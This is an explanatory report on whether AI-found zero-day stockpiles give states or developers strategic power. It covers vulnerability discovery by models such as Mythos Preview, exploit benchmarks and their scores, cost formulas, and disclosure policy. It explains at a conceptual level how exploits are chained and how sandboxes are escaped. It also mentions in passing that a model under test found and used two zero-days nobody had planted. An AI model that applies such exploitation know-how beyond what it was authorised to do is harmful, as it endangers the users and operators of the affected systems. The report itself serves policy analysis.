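# Stockpiled AI-found software vulnerabilities as a strategic asset

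## What zero-day vulnerabilities are, and what it means for an advantage not to spread

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its makers did not intend. Nearly every large program contains some. Intelligence agencies, armed forces, criminals and the companies that sell to them look for these flaws, and some keep their discoveries secret so that they can later read a target's messages, copy its files or damage its equipment. A stockpile is the set of undisclosed vulnerabilities and attack tools that one organisation, the holder, keeps for its own use. The holder may be a state agency, a company or an AI developer.

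Finding a valuable flaw used to take scarce experts weeks or months, which kept stockpiles small. AI systems have begun to do the same work. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so capable at hacking that the company withheld it from general release. According to *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland's CPPPE, a policy research centre, Anthropic instead gave selected technology partners access through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let defenders fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. A state or developer with an equally capable model could instead keep the flaws it found secret. Many accounts of how new technologies change the world imply that it could not gain real power over others this way unless another firm, agency or country also adopted the technology.

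### One flaw, from discovery to patch

Larkview is an invented program that opens scanned documents. Thousands of offices use it, including the port authority of a medium-sized country. Years ago, a programmer at the company that makes Larkview wrote a few lines of code that accept the size recorded in a scanned file without checking it. A file with a false size can make the program behave in ways nobody intended. Those lines are the vulnerability, and nobody notices them for years.

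One March an analyst at a foreign intelligence agency notices the flaw, and the agency keeps quiet. Larkview's maker doesn't know about the flaw, so there is no patch, which is a change to the software that removes a flaw. The flaw is now a zero-day. The name refers to the number of days the maker has known about it, as Ablon (2017) explains in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the American research organisation RAND. Ablon's own definition is a little wider and covers any vulnerability for which nobody has publicly released a fix, including one the maker knows about and is still repairing. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* set out to settle the meaning formally because security specialists use several phrases containing "zero day" and mean different things by them. The narrow sense is the useful one for a holder, because the flaw probably won't last long once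 the maker knows about it.

To use the flaw, the agency needs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Writing one can be quick. Ablon found a median of 22 days from an exploitable flaw to a working exploit. Suppose the agency's developers take about that long. Their exploit gives them control of Larkview but not the rest of the computer, because the operating system restricts what the program can touch. To get past that barrier, they use a second zero-day, in the operating system, that the agency has held for two years. Several exploits used in sequence are called a chain. The payload is the part of the attack that produces the effect once the attacker has access. At the port authority, the payload copies cargo records, but a different payload on the same chain might wipe the disks.

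The agency uses the chain sparingly for fourteen months. Then a graduate student in another country, testing document viewers for her thesis, independently finds the same flaw in Larkview, which is called a rediscovery. She tells the maker, which is disclosure, and six weeks later the maker publishes a patch. The patch makes the flaw an n-day, a publicly known vulnerability that some users have not yet patched.

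Some users take a long time to install a fix. According to the New Statesman's *Anthropic are having a laugh with Mythos* (2026), IT departments tend to look after a company's laptops and neglect its routers, printers, power supplies and industrial controllers. Fixing those may also mean shutting a factory or closing a building, which managers often judge too expensive. So the agency in the example loses access to the port authority's office computers within a week or two, but may keep access to a forgotten machine in a warehouse for years. The agency also still has its operating-system flaw, which the student's work did not affect. If it replaced the Larkview exploit, the chain would work again.

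### Why AI's effects might take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world gradually, over decades, much as electricity did. They think this because an invention has to pass through several slow stages before it affects anything outside the laboratory, not because they expect AI to stop improving.

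The essay *AI as Normal Technology* uses "invention" only for new AI methods, such as large language models, and "innovation" for making products that use those methods. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows, and it may need changes to the structure of firms, social norms and laws. A later guide in the newsletter of the same name describes four stages: capabilities, products, the learning users must do, and structural or legal adaptation. In a slide talk with the same title, Narayanan followed one case through the four stages, from language models to AI code editors, then to individuals who build simple apps with them, and finally to extreme personalisation.

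Each stage is slow for a different reason. The obstacle between capability and product is reliability. Epic, a medical-software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. Part of the trouble was that the model had learned from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, information that arrives too late to be useful. Users are slow as well. A survey cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that this use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Institutions are probably slowest of all, and Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the electric motor. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity barely showed in productivity figures. Factory owners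 who replaced steam with electric power gained little until they rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

In the newsletter guide, Narayanan and Kapoor summarize the thesis that AI's benefits and risks arrive when people deploy it, not when laboratories develop it. They add that "deployment is not diffusion", because a product that reaches hundreds of millions of people overnight may still change very little of what they do. Their example is OpenAI's "thinking" models, which fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used on a given day almost a year after release. After Mythos Preview's generation of models arrived, Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that he still expected the large effects to take decades (*Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, 2026).

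Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to the power of states, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Ding holds that countries differ greatly in their ability to spread an innovation through the whole economy, and that this ability strongly affects their power and growth. On his account, a country that invents something first but fails to spread it gains little from being first.

A stockpile of zero-days looks like an exception to the pattern in which a technology must spread before it does much for a country. The dynamo did little for a manufacturer until he had rebuilt his factory, and little for his country until many other manufacturers had done the same. The agency in the Larkview example needs no customers and no change in anyone's working habits, because the port authority and thousands of other offices installed Larkview long ago. Its secret also loses value with every additional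 person who learns of the flaw, whereas the dynamo became more valuable as it spread. If an AI system handed one agency several thousand such flaws, that agency might acquire great power over other countries' computers while the rest of the economy carried on as before. In *Mythos and National Power*, a podcast conversation with the former US officials Ben Buchanan and Michael Sulmeyer, Jordan Schneider similarly asked whether it would change the fighting if Ukraine had Mythos and Russia did not. Buchanan, who calls the model by far the best automated system for this work, also advises Anthropic.

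Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay leaves military AI out of its analysis because the subject involves classified capabilities and dynamics of its own. This case doesn't strictly contradict their thesis, because the agency's power still arrives at deployment, on the day it uses the chain. But it doesn't follow that the effects will take decades. That delay depends on markets, regulators and the habits of millions of people, none of which are involved when forty officials in one building deploy the chain.

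They do discuss hacking as a form of misuse, and they make two points that count against the stockpile. The first is that automated bug-finding tends to favour defenders, as long as the balance between attack and defence does not change, because defenders can search their own software and repair it before an attacker arrives. They point to Google, which has built language models into the automated testing of open-source code. The second is that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, so attempts to confine it to a few hands will fail. If they are right on both counts, defenders would repair some of the flaws the agency is keeping secret, and others would find some of them with their own models.

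But slow adoption, the centre of their economic argument, helps the agency here. An organisation that takes years to absorb a new technology may well take years to patch its industrial controllers, and the old exploits keep working until it does. The defenders' best hope is that some repairs need very little adoption, because a software maker can fix a flaw once and send the fix to every user. Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, describes how Mozilla used Mythos to find vulnerabilities in Firefox and then repaired them, so that no attacker will have those flaws again. The dispute over stockpiles therefore concerns the speed of several different processes, and writers who say only "diffusion" leave it unclear which one they mean.

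### Three things that "diffusion" can mean

General adoption means that many firms, agencies and people start using a technology. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly have this in mind, and electrification had to wait for it. The agency in the Larkview example does not need general adoption.

Spread to rivals means that other states, companies or criminals gain the same capability. They might find a single flaw, as when another agency finds the Larkview mistake and also keeps quiet, or they might gain the ability to find flaws in general. The second kind threatens a holder far more, since a rival with an equally good AI system can keep finding flaws. Some observers think it is already under way. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was speeding up cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight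 Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can confine these capabilities to benign actors. That is his interpretation, and a warning meant to make companies act is weak evidence of how many rivals have the capability.

Uptake inside the holder concerns the staff, training, authority and infrastructure the holder needs before it can use its zero-days. The flaw in Larkview is no help to an agency that has nobody who understands ports, no official who can approve an operation and no analysts to read the cargo records. An AI developer might have ten thousand zero-days but none of these resources.

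The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed a theory of this third process in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), though for ships and weapons rather than software. Under his adoption-capacity theory, a state or other actor that wants to adopt a new way of fighting needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation able to change its recruiting, training or operations to suit. Innovations differ in how much of each they require. A state that lacks the money will look for substitutes, such as an alliance with someone who has the weapon. When an innovation would require an armed service to overhaul itself, fewer actors adopt it, and the first to do so keeps its lead for longer.

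Heavy organisational demands would protect a holder that has already met them, because rivals could copy the exploits and still be unable to use them. They would also hold back a newcomer, including an AI developer that suddenly acquired a large stockpile. Money seems to be the smaller obstacle. According to the New Statesman, some of the vulnerabilities that Mythos found cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing power, a small sum for a state and one that many criminals could afford. If searching becomes cheap for everyone, Horowitz's reasoning implies that any remaining lead should depend mainly on organisation.

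An organisation's flexibility is hard to measure. When Horowitz tested the theory on terrorist groups and the spread of suicide bombing, he used a group's age to indicate how flexible it was. Critics on the forum H-Diplo/ISSF objected that this did not match the management research behind the theory, and that a group's size would have been a better measure. If scholars cannot agree on a measure for organisations whose record is fairly public, a reliable score for a secret agency's readiness to use ten thousand exploits is unlikely. The theory is more useful for identifying where obstacles may arise than for predicting who will overcome them.

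### What a stockpile would have to do

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. For a state or a company, much of that environment consists of other states and companies with their own aims. A stockpile is therefore a strategic asset if it gives its holder a continuing ability to change what others can do or choose to do, beyond what they can do in return. To qualify, a stockpile has to meet three conditions.

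A stockpile of zero-day vulnerabilities gives its holder an advantage only while rivals don't have the same flaws. If a rival has them too, both sides can attack and the advantage cancels out. The holder can even end up worse off, because a rival that knows about a flaw can quietly protect its own computers while leaving the holder's exposed. Rivals could get the same flaws by finding them independently, stealing them, or using a competing AI system of similar quality.

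The stockpile must also last, which is different from staying exclusive. In the example, no rival agency ever learned of the Larkview mistake, but a student's report still ended its usefulness. If a thief instead copies an exploit and uses it carefully, it keeps working for both parties but is no longer exclusive. A stockpile can last even when its individual flaws don't, as long as the holder finds new ones as fast as it loses old ones. AI might make that possible if it speeds up the holder's searches more than it speeds up everyone else's repairs.

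Finally, the holder must be able to turn the flaws into effects that matter. Its own organization must put them to use, though no one else needs to, and even a well-run operation may achieve little. Copying a port's cargo records tells the agency what the port is shipping but does not make the port's government change its policy. The best-known attempt at something larger is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant, and analysts still argue over how much the states behind it gained.

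The sections that follow test these conditions against the evidence, starting with how many flaws AI systems can actually find.

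## How AI systems find vulnerabilities, and how many they have found

Security researchers were searching large programs automatically long before language models could help. One of their main tools is fuzzing, which feeds a program millions of random inputs and checks for crashes. Fuzzing takes few resources, and a crash is clear evidence of a bug. But a fuzzer doesn't account for what the program is meant to do, so it misses flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in.

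A language model can look for vulnerabilities by reading a program's code and comparing what it does with what it should do. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers use a model this way. They put a program and its source code in a container, a sealed environment with no internet connection, and give the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where it might fail, runs the program to test the guess and tries again. It then either reports that it found nothing or writes a bug report with steps for reproducing the flaw.

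The model first scores every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain something interesting. The researchers then run many copies of the model at once, giving each a different file to concentrate on so that they don't find the same bug hundreds of times. The copies start with the highest-scoring files, such as those that handle raw data from the internet, and leave files that only define constants until last. At the end, a fresh copy judges whether each reported bug is "real and interesting", which removes flaws that exist but would affect almost nobody. When the source code is secret, the model first reconstructs a plausible version from the finished program, then searches that version.

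The reports are more reliable for some kinds of flaw than for others. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. A standard tool detects these as the program runs, so reports of them are rarely false alarms. When Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, sent Mozilla 112 such bugs in Firefox, all 112 were genuine. No comparable tool exists for flaws like a faulty login page. The model can find such flaws, but someone has to check whether each one is real.

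### A flaw that lasted 27 years

OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver tells the sender which pieces have arrived, and in 1998 OpenBSD's developers added code to keep track of the gaps. The code checked that the end of a reported range made sense but not the start, a mistake that was harmless by itself.

Mythos Preview found the first mistake and then a second, in code that could run only if one number was both too low and too high. That is impossible in ordinary arithmetic, but computers store such numbers in a fixed amount of space, and a large enough number wraps round like a car's odometer. An extreme starting value could therefore pass both tests. Anyone able to connect to an OpenBSD machine could have crashed it remotely. OpenBSD's developers have since patched the flaw.

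A fuzzer would have been very unlikely to hit on the absurd value and the right circumstances together. Similarly, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed so heavily that they have written whole papers about it. The flaw appears only when a single video frame contains more than 65,000 slices, while real videos use a handful.

The model ran about a thousand times on OpenBSD, at a total cost of just under $20,000, and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be, so the total is a fairer measure of the cost. That flaw was the most critical one the search found in OpenBSD, but it could only be used to crash the machine, so the search would have been of little use to an intelligence agency that wanted to read files on OpenBSD computers.

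### From planted flaws to real ones

In August 2016 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge. Seven computer systems searched the same programs for flaws, patched their own copies and attacked their opponents' copies, with no human help. The organisers had written the programs for the contest, though, and ran them on a stripped-down operating system.

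Google's Big Sleep, a joint project of DeepMind and the Project Zero security team, used language models to look for vulnerabilities in real-world software. In 2024 it found a flaw in SQLite, a database engine built into many phones and browsers, and the developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release.

In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs. The finalists' systems, which combined language models with older methods such as fuzzing, found 77% of them and patched 61%. The organisers could calculate these percentages because they knew how many flaws they had planted. Nobody knows how many flaws a real browser or operating system contains, so the totals for Mythos Preview include only the flaws it found, and there is no way to tell what share it missed.

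### What Anthropic and its partners reported

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, it said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders could check very little of this because more than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic withheld the details. For some of the flaws, it published a cryptographic fingerprint of the report, so that once the report comes out, anyone can confirm that Anthropic had it in April.

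Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026), Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity. Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox during an earlier two-week search.

The other figure, 181, is the number of successful attempts to write an exploit. Carlini and colleagues took flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox's script engine and had each model try to exploit them. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Many of the 181 are probably repeat successes against the same flaws, since Opus 4.6 had found far fewer flaws than that. The exploits also ran against the script engine alone, so an attacker would have needed more flaws to take over someone's computer.

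Project Glasswing has about 50 partners, including Cloudflare, Amazon's AWS and Cisco, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the project found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in its first month. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of which it rated high or critical, and its team thought the false-positive rate was lower than that of human testers.

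Anthropic gives only a total for the partners, without separating suspected flaws from confirmed ones. A foreign agency also could not expect to find as many flaws with the same model. The partners were searching their own code, with access to the source and to colleagues who could explain what it was for. An outsider would often have only the finished program, and not even that for software that runs solely on a company's own servers. Source code helps the model find flaws. The Decoder reported that in tests by the security firm XBOW, the model missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it also had the source.

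### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

Pesoli and colleagues complain that public debate uses the word "bug" for things of very different value. They distinguish a candidate, a model's suspicion that a flaw exists, from a vulnerability that the software's maintainers accept as genuine. Exploitable vulnerabilities are rarer still, because they also need a credible path for an attack. Anthropic's search of more than 1,000 open-source projects illustrates the difference most clearly, because the company published counts for most of the stages. These are the figures for 22 May 2026.

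| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 |
| Candidates that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of those, candidates that specialists had checked | 1,752 |
| Genuine flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Genuine flaws that the specialists also considered high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

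Six outside security firms did nearly all of the checking, and they had reviewed little more than a quarter of the severe candidates. Anthropic projects that checking the rest will bring the total of confirmed severe flaws to nearly 3,900, or 62.4% of the 6,202 candidates. This assumes that the unchecked candidates are as likely to be confirmed as the checked ones. Carlini and colleagues said in April that they sent the highest-severity bugs to human reviewers first. If the firms were still following that order in May, 3,900 is probably too high, because the remaining candidates would be less likely to be confirmed as severe.

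The specialists checked 1,752 candidates and found that 9.4% were not real vulnerabilities, a low false-positive rate for software that many people had already examined. The model was less reliable at rating severity, and another 28% of the candidates were genuine but less serious than it had rated them. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. In the May figures, reviewers upheld a severe rating for only 69% of the flaws they judged genuine. The April sample may have included milder flaws that are easier to rate, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the May sample is much larger and a better guide.

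The last two rows of the table are not strict subsets of the rows above. Some maintainers asked to receive reports before anyone had checked them, and 175 of the flaws Anthropic reported this way were rated severe only by the model. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed vulnerabilities.

Only 14% of the reported severe flaws had a patch, which reflects the maintainers' capacity more than the model's ability. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, take two weeks on average to fix a severe bug, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The count was also early, since maintainers usually have 90 days before the finder makes a flaw public, and it may have missed fixes that maintainers didn't announce. Mozilla could repair its 271 flaws much faster because it owns the code and employs the people who work on it. One repaired flaw was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions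 of devices. It would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a bank's website belongs to the bank.

An agency that kept the flaws it found secret would never reach the last two rows of the table, but it would still need to do the work in the middle rows. Anthropic could hire six firms to check its candidate flaws and could rely on maintainers to reject the mistakes that slipped through. The agency would have to do all of that checking with cleared staff, and nobody outside would correct its errors.

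### What a finding costs

Pesoli and colleagues put this into a simple formula. The cost per validated finding is the cost of searching plus the cost of checking, divided by the number of candidates multiplied by the share that prove genuine:

cost per validated finding = (search + checking) ÷ (candidates × share genuine)

A calculation with invented labour figures shows why a low false-positive rate can matter more than a long list of findings. Suppose the "several dozen" findings from the $20,000 OpenBSD search were 40, a specialist on $100 an hour needs five hours to check each one, and 90% are genuine. Checking then costs another $20,000, bringing the total to about $1,100 for each of the 36 genuine flaws. If a search with a worse model also cost $20,000 but produced 400 candidates, of which 36 were genuine, checking would cost $200,000 and the total would be about $6,100 per genuine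 flaw.

A working exploit costs more, because somebody has to try to build one for each genuine flaw and many attempts will fail. So the formula for exploits adds the cost of those attempts to the numerator and multiplies the denominator by the share of flaws that are exploitable. AI is reducing this cost as well. Jaeho Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each before users had received the updates.

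These sums are tiny compared with what exploit brokers pay. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense reportedly offered between $5 million and $7 million for an iPhone zero-day. Pesoli and colleagues argue that the comparison is misleading because the buyer wants exclusive access that works reliably and undetected on a current phone. A validated finding in an open-source library is a much cruder product. AI may lower the price of reliable, undetected exploits too, but a low cost per bug is not evidence that it already has.

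### How much of the jump is new

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, separates two claims that Anthropic had made together. The evidence is strong for the claim about building exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

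It concluded that the size of the advance in finding flaws was unclear. Recorded high and critical vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise may not be due to the model alone, because the organisations were also spending far more on the search than before, partly with Anthropic's credits. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic publicised. This is limited evidence that such models could have found the flaws themselves, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in an entire operating system.

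The sceptics' best evidence comes from curl, a data transfer tool that is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners when Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in it. One was real but of low severity, and the other four were false positives. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. One program can't settle the matter, but this result suggests that the totals from Project Glasswing include a large backlog of existing bugs, and that a second search of the same code would find far fewer.

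Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery is mostly that it produces fewer false positives and better judges which flaws matter. This is a smaller claim than Anthropic's, but the cost formula shows why such an advantage could be very valuable to someone holding a stockpile. Building an exploit also proves that a flaw is real, so a model that can build exploits is better able to rule out false positives.

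### ExploitBench, and the step from flaw to exploit

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures only the second skill, exploiting flaws that are already known. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page scripts in Chrome and Edge. For each one, the model receives the flawed version of V8, a description of the flaw and the patch. It then has 300 turns to get as far as it can through 16 steps. The first steps are reaching the faulty code and causing a crash. In later steps, the model gains some control inside V8's sandbox, which isolates the engine from the rest of the browser, and then escapes the sandbox. At the last step it can run any code, which amounts to taking over the program. Automatic tests, rather than another model, verify each step.

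Lee and Brumley tried eight generally available models. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached the top, on a single flaw and only when it ran through OpenAI's own software. Mythos Preview reached it on 18 of the 41 flaws. Brumley presented results from runs with occasional hints at a security conference, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) gives the counts as 21 for Mythos Preview and two for GPT-5.5. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and the benchmark's developers checked the transcripts. Brumley warned against drawing broad conclusions from one target, since the same models might do better or worse against an ordinary web application.

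CAISI, the US government's body for testing AI, built its own version of the benchmark and tested the models itself. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives Mythos Preview 57.2, GPT-5.5 40.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 38.1. These scores are percentages of all the steps on the ladder across the 41 flaws, so a model earns points even if it only makes V8 crash. The scores don't mean that Mythos Preview exploited 57% of the flaws, and they make its lead look smaller than the count of complete takeovers does. On a separate CAISI test of difficult hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview by 70.5 to 65.6.

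Results like that one encouraged the belief that the two models were about equal. In May, Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) cited tests by Britain's AI Security Institute that supported this view. Epoch AI found two reasons for the confusion. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and several older benchmarks were so nearly solved that their scores no longer separated strong models.

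Newer models have since passed Mythos Preview's score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports ExploitBench scores of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, 78.5% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and 70% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI was reporting on its own product, and its set-up may differ from CAISI's. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were further behind. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32% and achieved no complete takeovers.

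A perfect score on 41 public flaws may mean the model had already read about them, so OpenAI built a second test from flaws at most three months old. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because OpenAI discusses the newer test in terms of complete takeovers instead of steps on the ladder. Even so, the recent flaws are closer to what a stockpile holder would have, since nobody has written about a zero-day. During the test, Astra also found and used two zero-days that OpenAI had not put there, and OpenAI says it is reporting them to the maintainers.

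*ExploitGym* (2026) is broader, covering 898 known flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 of them and GPT-5.5 for 120. The benchmark's developers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of the flaws are exploitable, even with the standard protections switched off. On that estimate, Mythos Preview exploited roughly a quarter of the exploitable flaws.

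Carlini and colleagues ran a similar test on flaws in the Linux kernel alone. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory errors. The model picked out 40 as potentially exploitable and built working exploits for more than half of them. If it could exploit the same share of the 1,094 confirmed severe flaws in open-source software, somewhat more than 200 would yield an exploit. That is a very rough guess, because Linux memory errors aren't typical of the flaws in a thousand assorted projects, and some of those projects won't interest an intelligence agency.

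The Linux exploits were also limited, because they gave full control only to someone who already had an ordinary account on the machine, much as the operating-system flaw did in the Larkview chain. Mythos Preview found many Linux flaws that a remote attacker could trigger, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of protection. It did better against FreeBSD, another operating system, where the usual protections did not cover one piece of faulty code that was 17 years old. The model found that flaw and wrote an exploit for it in several hours, with no human help after the first request. The exploit gave anyone on the internet complete control of an affected server.

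## How governments and AI developers decide to keep or disclose a flaw

Anthropic told FreeBSD's developers about the 17-year-old flaw so that they could fix it. An intelligence agency with the same exploit would have had a strong reason to keep the flaw secret, but also a reason to disclose it if its own government used FreeBSD. The United States published its procedure for making this choice in 2017, and Britain published its own a year later. AI developers now face the same choice and set their own rules.

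### Where states get their vulnerabilities

Intelligence agencies find many flaws through their own research. The United States was one of the earliest and most prolific users of zero-days, according to *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026), an article on the national-security site Lawfare. The country's main hackers work at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the US government's.

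Agencies also buy flaws. Budget documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which the Washington Post reported in 2013, showed that the NSA had set aside about $25 million that year for covert purchases of vulnerabilities. A buyer doesn't always learn what the flaw is. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to open an iPhone used by a gunman in San Bernardino, California. The FBI then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details.

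Since September 2021, China has legally required companies that supply network products there to report any flaw in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. Few makers can finish a patch that quickly, so the ministry learns of most flaws while attackers can still exploit them. The rule also forbids anyone from sharing an undisclosed flaw with a foreign organisation other than the product's maker.

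The 48-hour duty does not cover independent researchers. The rule only encourages them to report, but the ministry still expects them to. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging tool used across the internet, and told its developers. The ministry suspended the company from an information-sharing partnership for six months because it had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traced how reports travel from the ministry's database to organisations that work with China's civilian intelligence service. This shows that Chinese spies can see the reports, but it is much less clear how many they have turned into exploits.

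AI is now one of these sources. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model and support its use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. At the time, the Pentagon was in a legal fight with Anthropic, which it had labelled a supply-chain risk after the company tried to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. The Pentagon exempted the NSA's access from the ban.

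Much of this remains unconfirmed. Semafor's story relied on the Financial Times report, so it doesn't corroborate it. The Decoder puts the operations in China and Iran in its headline, but in the text it claims only that Mythos "could be used" to break into networks there. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's engineers take part in live operations and what the NSA uses the model for. NSA staff might be using it to find new zero-days, which would enlarge the stockpile, to write exploits for flaws the agency already had, or to do routine work inside networks they had already entered.

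### From Heartbleed to a published charter

The US government has had a Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) since 2010. "Equities" means the competing interests that different agencies have in a flaw. Few outsiders had heard of the process until April 2014, when researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the open-source library that encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Attackers could use the flaw to read pieces of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. Bloomberg, citing two unnamed people, reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it. The agency denied this, and Bloomberg's account remains unproven.

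Michael Daniel, who later co-wrote *After the Flood*, was then President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. He responded with a blog post listing the questions he wanted answered before an agency kept a flaw, such as how widely people used the software and how likely someone else was to find the flaw. He acknowledged that the government kept some flaws, but argued that a huge stockpile would leave Americans unprotected.

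Two years later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA attack tools. The leak increased pressure for openness. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) presents the new VEP charter of 15 November 2017 as the Trump administration's response. The Open Technology Institute, which had pushed for reform of what it called a "highly secretive process", welcomed the charter's publication in New America's *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017).

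The White House's charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), makes disclosure the normal outcome. An agency that wants to keep a flaw needs "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

### A flaw's route through the VEP

If the agency that found the Larkview flaw were American, it would have to submit the flaw to the VEP, because the flaw is newly discovered and not publicly known. "Newly discovered" covers anything found after 16 February 2010, when the original process took effect. The agency would send the flaw to an executive secretariat and recommend either telling the maker or keeping it secret. The NSA runs that secretariat, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*. It is also perhaps the agency with the most to gain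 from keeping flaws secret.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The secretariat notifies the other agencies | 1 business day |
| Agencies with an interest in the flaw agree or object | 5 business days |
| Objectors and the submitting agency try to settle the matter | 7 business days |
| The Equities Review Board decides unresolved cases | Monthly meetings, or sooner if urgent |
| After a decision to disclose, the submitting agency tells the maker | 7 business days where possible |
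| After a decision to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it | Every year |

Ten departments and agencies sit on the Equities Review Board: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense, Commerce and the CIA. Justice's representation includes the FBI, and Defense's includes the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. The board looks for consensus and votes if it can't reach one. An agency that disagrees with the result can appeal to the National Security Council.

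Officials consider defence first. For Larkview, they would ask how many people use it, what access an attacker would need, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and whether enough users would install a patch to outweigh the harm of alerting attackers. They would then ask what the flaw could do for spies, soldiers or police, and whether another method would work as well. They must also consider how companies and foreign partners would react if they learned that the government had known. The charter assigns no weights to these considerations, so two boards could reach opposite decisions from the same answers.

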